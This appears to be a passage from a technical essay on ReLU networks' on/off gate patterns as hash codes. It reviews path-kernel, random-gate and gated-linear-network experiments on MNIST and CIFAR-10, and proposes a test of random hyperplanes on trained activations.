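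The simplest intervention replaces the on/off pattern in one layer of a trained network with the pattern from a different image. Neurons with the same state for both images behave as before. A neuron that is switched off now outputs zero, and one that is switched on outputs a negative number, which the next layer never received during training. Accuracy would probably fall, but many meaningless changes would also lower it, so the test needs a control.

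When one input's on/off pattern is replaced with another's, flipping the same number of gates at random is too harsh a control. In an ideal hash, two inputs at angle θ differ in a fraction θ/π of their bits, but the neurons whose bits differ account for only (θ − sin θ cos θ)/π of the squared length of either preactivation vector. At 36 degrees, that is 20 per cent of the bits but only 5 per cent of the squared length, because most of these neurons have preactivations close to zero. Flipping 20 per cent of the gates at random would affect 20 per cent of the squared length. A fair control would flip the gates of neurons with equally small preactivations.

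Even with that control, the weights remain tuned to the old gates. A network might work well with different gates if its weights could adapt to them, so experiments that retrain the weights are more informative.

### One network for the gates, another for the weights

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) used pairs of networks with the same architecture. The first is an ordinary ReLU network, used only to turn an image into a pattern of gates. The second classifies the same image, but each of its neurons multiplies its preactivation by the gate of the matching neuron in the first network.

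The first network is never trained when the gates are fixed and random, and is trained and then frozen when they are fixed and learned. In both cases the second network starts from random weights and learns from the labels, so any difference in accuracy comes from the gates.

In a third setting, both networks start from random weights and train together. An on/off gate provides no gradient for training, so this setting uses a soft gate, 1/(1 + e^(−4q)), where q is the preactivation. The gate is 0.60 at q = 0.1 and 0.98 at q = 1, so it passes on some information about magnitude, which a sign code would discard.

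### Counting open paths

Lakshminarayanan and Singh analyse the second network by dividing it into paths. A path starts at one input number, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. A path is open if every gate along it is on. Each open path contributes its input number multiplied by all the weights along it, and the network's output is the sum of these contributions. Their MNIST network has four hidden layers of 128 neurons, which gives about 210 billion paths to each output.

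Two images use similar parts of the network if many paths are open for both. The path kernel measures this similarity:

K(x, y) = (x·y) × (number of paths from one input that are open for both x and y).

In a fully connected network without skip connections, the number is the same for every input. As the second network becomes infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to a kernel method that uses a constant multiple of this kernel, provided the gates stay fixed and the network's initial weights are independent of them.

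*Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021) points out that the number of shared paths is the product, over the hidden layers, of the number of neurons that are on for both images. Suppose each image switches on 64 neurons in each of four layers, and two images have 32 of these in common in every layer. They share half of their active neurons but only a sixteenth of their open paths. Hamming distance over the whole network adds up the differences in each layer instead of multiplying the overlaps, and it counts neurons that are off for both images as agreement, so it can rank pairs of images differently from the path kernel.

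For a very wide untrained network without biases, the path kernel depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them. Of the neurons that are on for one input, a fraction 1 − θ/π are also on for another at angle θ. In the first layer, inputs 40 degrees apart therefore share 78 per cent of their active neurons, and inputs 60 degrees apart share 67 per cent. Over four layers these fractions multiply, with the angles shrinking at each layer, so the inputs share 41 and 27 per cent of their active paths. The two angles move closer together with depth, but the multiplication more than compensates, so a deep network with random gates can distinguish the two pairs better than a shallow one.

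### What learned gates add

The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The last column gives the proportion by which fixed learned gates closed the gap between random gates and the ordinary network. SGD and Adam are standard training methods. Global average pooling averages each channel over the whole image before the final layers.

| Data and network | Training | Random gates | Gates trained jointly | Fixed learned gates | Ordinary network | Gap closed |
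|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | SGD | 95.85 | 97.86 | 97.10 | 97.85 | 63% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adam | 96.02 | 98.22 | 97.82 | 98.14 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | SGD | 58.92 | 63.21 | 63.06 | 67.02 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Adam | 64.86 | 69.45 | 71.40 | 72.43 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, with global average pooling | SGD | 67.36 | 74.57 | 78.52 | 78.90 | 97% |
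| CIFAR-10, with global average pooling | Adam | 67.09 | 77.12 | 79.68 | 80.32 | 95% |

These figures are averages of the best test accuracy reached in each of five runs. Using the best accuracy probably makes every figure slightly too high. All the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, so they differ in how well they handled new ones.

Random gates are very useful even without being trained. If every gate were always on, the network would be at best a linear classifier, and linear classifiers typically reach about 92 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 40 per cent on CIFAR-10. The 67 per cent on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from random gates, a convolutional architecture and trained weights. The second network reached almost the same accuracy whether it started from the gate network's weights, as in an ordinary ReLU network, or from independent ones (67.08 against 67.09 per cent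 with Adam and pooling).

Learned gates can improve accuracy only a little on MNIST. With SGD, fixed learned gates reach 97.10 per cent, about the same as nearest neighbours on raw pixels. On CIFAR-10 with pooling and Adam, learned gates add 12.6 points, and the ordinary network scores only 0.6 points higher. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the information a network learns is stored in its gates. This fits the networks with pooling but is too general, because learned gates recovered only about half of the gap in the plain convolutional network trained with SGD.

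They also took gates from a network at six stages of training, spaced ten passes through the data apart, and trained a new second network with each set. Accuracy rose at every stage, from 72 per cent with the earliest gates to 79.43 per cent with the last. The images and architecture stayed the same, so the improvement must come from how training changed the gates.

A smaller experiment tracked the path kernel during training on 200 images of the digits 4 and 7. Lakshminarayanan and Singh scale the kernel matrix H so that its diagonal adds up to 1, label the digits −1 and +1, and calculate yᵀH⁻¹y, where y is the list of labels. If there were only two images, with equal diagonal entries in H and an off-diagonal entry a times as large, this score would be 4/(1 − a) for images of different classes and 4/(1 + a) for images of the same class. The score falls when images of different classes become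 less similar or images of the same class become more similar, so a low score means that images share paths mostly within their own class. The score fell during training, and since the inner products between images never change, the shared paths must have come to match the classes more closely.

Together these results are strong evidence against the training-level claim for networks of this size. They leave the code-level claim open, because the learned gates may be an ordinary hash of activations that training has rearranged.

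The number of gates also affects the size of the advantage. Lakshminarayanan and Singh compare their results with those of Arora and colleagues' (2019) kernel method, which is equivalent to an infinitely wide convolutional network with pooling, whose gates hardly change during training. The kernel method reached 77.43 per cent on CIFAR-10, about 10 points more than Lakshminarayanan and Singh's finite network with random gates. The comparison is rough, because Arora and colleagues' matching finite network reached 83.30 per cent and so evidently differed from Lakshminarayanan and Singh's. Still, it suggests that a much wider network with random gates might close much of the 12.6-point gap. If so, the main benefit of learning the gates is that fewer are needed, as one would expect if learned gates hash activations in which the classes are farther apart.

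### A second network that never receives the image

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) gave the second network a constant input of 1 instead of the image, so information about the image reached it only through the gates. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same. This is possible because replacing the image removes the factor x·y from the path kernel but keeps the count of shared paths.

The gate experiments resemble probing, because a second network with a constant input is in effect a large nonlinear probe on the gates. Even a linear probe does well on the codes of an accurate classifier, as He and colleagues found. The comparison between learned and random gates under the same training is stronger evidence. The constant-input tests also used soft gates, so some magnitude information may have reached the second network.

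Another test scrambled the order of the gates. The network had four convolutional layers of equal width, and the experimenters tried all 24 orders of applying the layers' gates in the second network, keeping each order fixed during training and testing. Accuracy did not change significantly, as the theory predicts, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. The second network evidently doesn't need to receive simple features before complex ones. The first network still computed its gates in the usual order, so depth may still matter for producing them.

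### Networks that learn with random gates

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, studied the case of one hidden layer, where more can be proved. Each of their neurons has two weight vectors. A random vector u, which never changes, sets the gate, and a trained vector w sets the value. The neuron outputs w·x if u·x is zero or more, and zero otherwise. For inputs of length 1 at angle θ, the kernel of a wide network of such neurons is

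(1/2 − θ/(2π)) cos θ,

which is the chance that a random gate is on for both inputs, multiplied by the inputs' inner product. Such a network can learn complicated functions, but the only similarity it uses is the angle between raw inputs.

Fiat and colleagues first tested memorisation. Their random-gate network needs roughly m/d neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, to fit m random examples of d numbers each. That is close to the minimum, because the network then has about as many trainable weights as examples. In simulations, an ordinary ReLU network needed about the same number of neurons. When both networks were too small to fit every example, the ReLU network performed about as well as a random-gate network with twice as many neurons. Because random labels have no class structure to learn, this twofold difference measures how much adjustable gates help through flexibility alone.

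On real data the difference was also small. ReLU networks did slightly better on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Their advantage was more visible when a single hyperplane separated the two classes, perhaps because only a trained gate can turn towards that hyperplane. Both kinds of network failed completely at deciding whether a list of 100 signs contained an even number of minuses. These experiments used only one hidden layer, so the gates had no learned activations to hash. The larger gains on CIFAR-10 came from deeper networks, whose later gates do hash learned activations.

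Gated linear networks use random gates at every depth. In *Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019), each neuron has a collection of weight vectors and a few random hyperplanes. The weight vector it uses depends on which side of each hyperplane the input lies, so four hyperplanes select one of 16 vectors. Each neuron predicts the label directly and adjusts only the weights it has just used. No error signal passes backwards through the layers. The hyperplanes in every layer act on the original input, so the gates together form a random hash of the pixels.

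For a given input, the network reduces to a product of the weight matrices that the gates select. Veness and colleagues justify the random hyperplanes with Charikar's result that inputs separated by a small angle get similar codes. Such inputs therefore get similar matrices and similar predictions. When the network learns from one example, its predictions change most for inputs that share most of that example's gates.

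However, their hyperplanes have random offsets, and Charikar's formula applies only to hyperplanes without offsets. The directions have length 1, and the offsets have a standard deviation of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two MNIST images of length 9 with a 60-degree angle between them would differ in about 10 per cent of the gates, instead of the 33 per cent the formula gives. The codes would then follow Euclidean distance more closely than angle.

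These networks reached 98 per cent on MNIST after one pass through the training images. The digits had been straightened beforehand, which makes them easier to classify, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table above. In another test, the network learned eight tasks in turn, each a version of MNIST with the pixels scrambled differently. It retained its performance on earlier tasks better than a standard network with a method designed to prevent forgetting, unless that network made ten passes through the data. Veness and colleagues suggest that different tasks get very different codes and so use largely different weights, and describe the gating as "an implicit weight hashing mechanism".

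The gates in these networks affect every prediction, although nothing about them is learned. A successful intervention on a network's gates therefore does not by itself show that the gates have learned meanings. Accuracy alone doesn't show this either, because *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017) proves that a large enough network of this kind, with suitable gates, will learn any continuous density function to any desired accuracy. Random gates therefore have to be compared with learned ones in networks of the same size.

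### Training the hyperplanes without bending them

In an ordinary deep network, only the first layer's gates switch along flat hyperplanes in the input space. Later gates switch along surfaces that bend wherever an earlier gate changes. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) introduced a version in which the gate network has no nonlinearity. Every preactivation in that network is a weighted sum of the pixels, so every gate, at any depth, records which side of one hyperplane the input is on. A path is open where all its gates are on. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that this region is always convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces.

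This is about as close as a trained network can come to a random-hyperplane hash of the pixels with learned directions in place of random ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it recovered at least 83.5 per cent of the accuracy of two strong image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-110. Because this figure is a ratio of accuracies, it overstates the recovery. The random gates in the last row of the table above also reach 83.5 per cent (67.09/80.32), although they close none of the gap. The linear gates may still be better than random ones, since their lowest ratio may come from the harder dataset.

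Jointly trained gates from an ordinary ReLU network came within about 3 points of the original networks, while linear gates fell considerably further behind. So if a learned metric explains the success of learned gates, it must depend on the nonlinear rearrangement in the lower layers as well as any linear stretch of the pixels.

The arrangement of the gates also mattered. A 16-layer network whose gates each came from a single linear step scored about 10 points higher than a combination of 16 separate shallow ReLU networks. This may be because stacking gates multiplies the overlaps, while combining separate networks adds their kernels, but the two systems also differed in other ways.

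### Random hyperplanes on trained activations

None of these experiments separates learned activations from learned hyperplanes. The random gates on CIFAR-10 came from an untrained network, so both the activations and the hyperplanes differed from the trained network's. To determine whether the code-level claim holds, an experiment would have to keep the trained activations and change only the hyperplanes. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

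The experiment would use two networks, one already trained and left unchanged, and the other trained from scratch. At each layer of the first network, the experimenter would take a random hash of the layer's inputs, matched to the layer's own code as in the earlier comparisons, and use the hash bits as gates in the second network. The first network would still use its own gates, so replacing the gates read from one layer would not change its activations in the next.

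In the table, gates from an untrained network gave 67.09 per cent on CIFAR-10 with pooling and Adam, and learned gates gave 79.68 per cent. If random hyperplanes on the trained activations gave 78 per cent, they would account for 87 per cent of the improvement, and the exact position of the learned hyperplanes would matter little. A result near 67 per cent would mean that most of the improvement depends on the layer's own weights. Random weights with the trained covariance could then show whether the layer's weights supply only a learned metric, which would leave the code-level claim intact, or also place individual hyperplanes in useful positions.

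The last layers could hide a difference lower down. Their activations are already so well sorted by class that almost any hyperplanes would give good gates, and the second network could use those gates alone. Testing one layer at a time would avoid this. The second network would have a single hidden layer and a constant input, so that the pixels can't contribute. The experimenter should also repeat the test at several widths, since random hyperplanes that do worse with 100 gates might do as well with 10,000.
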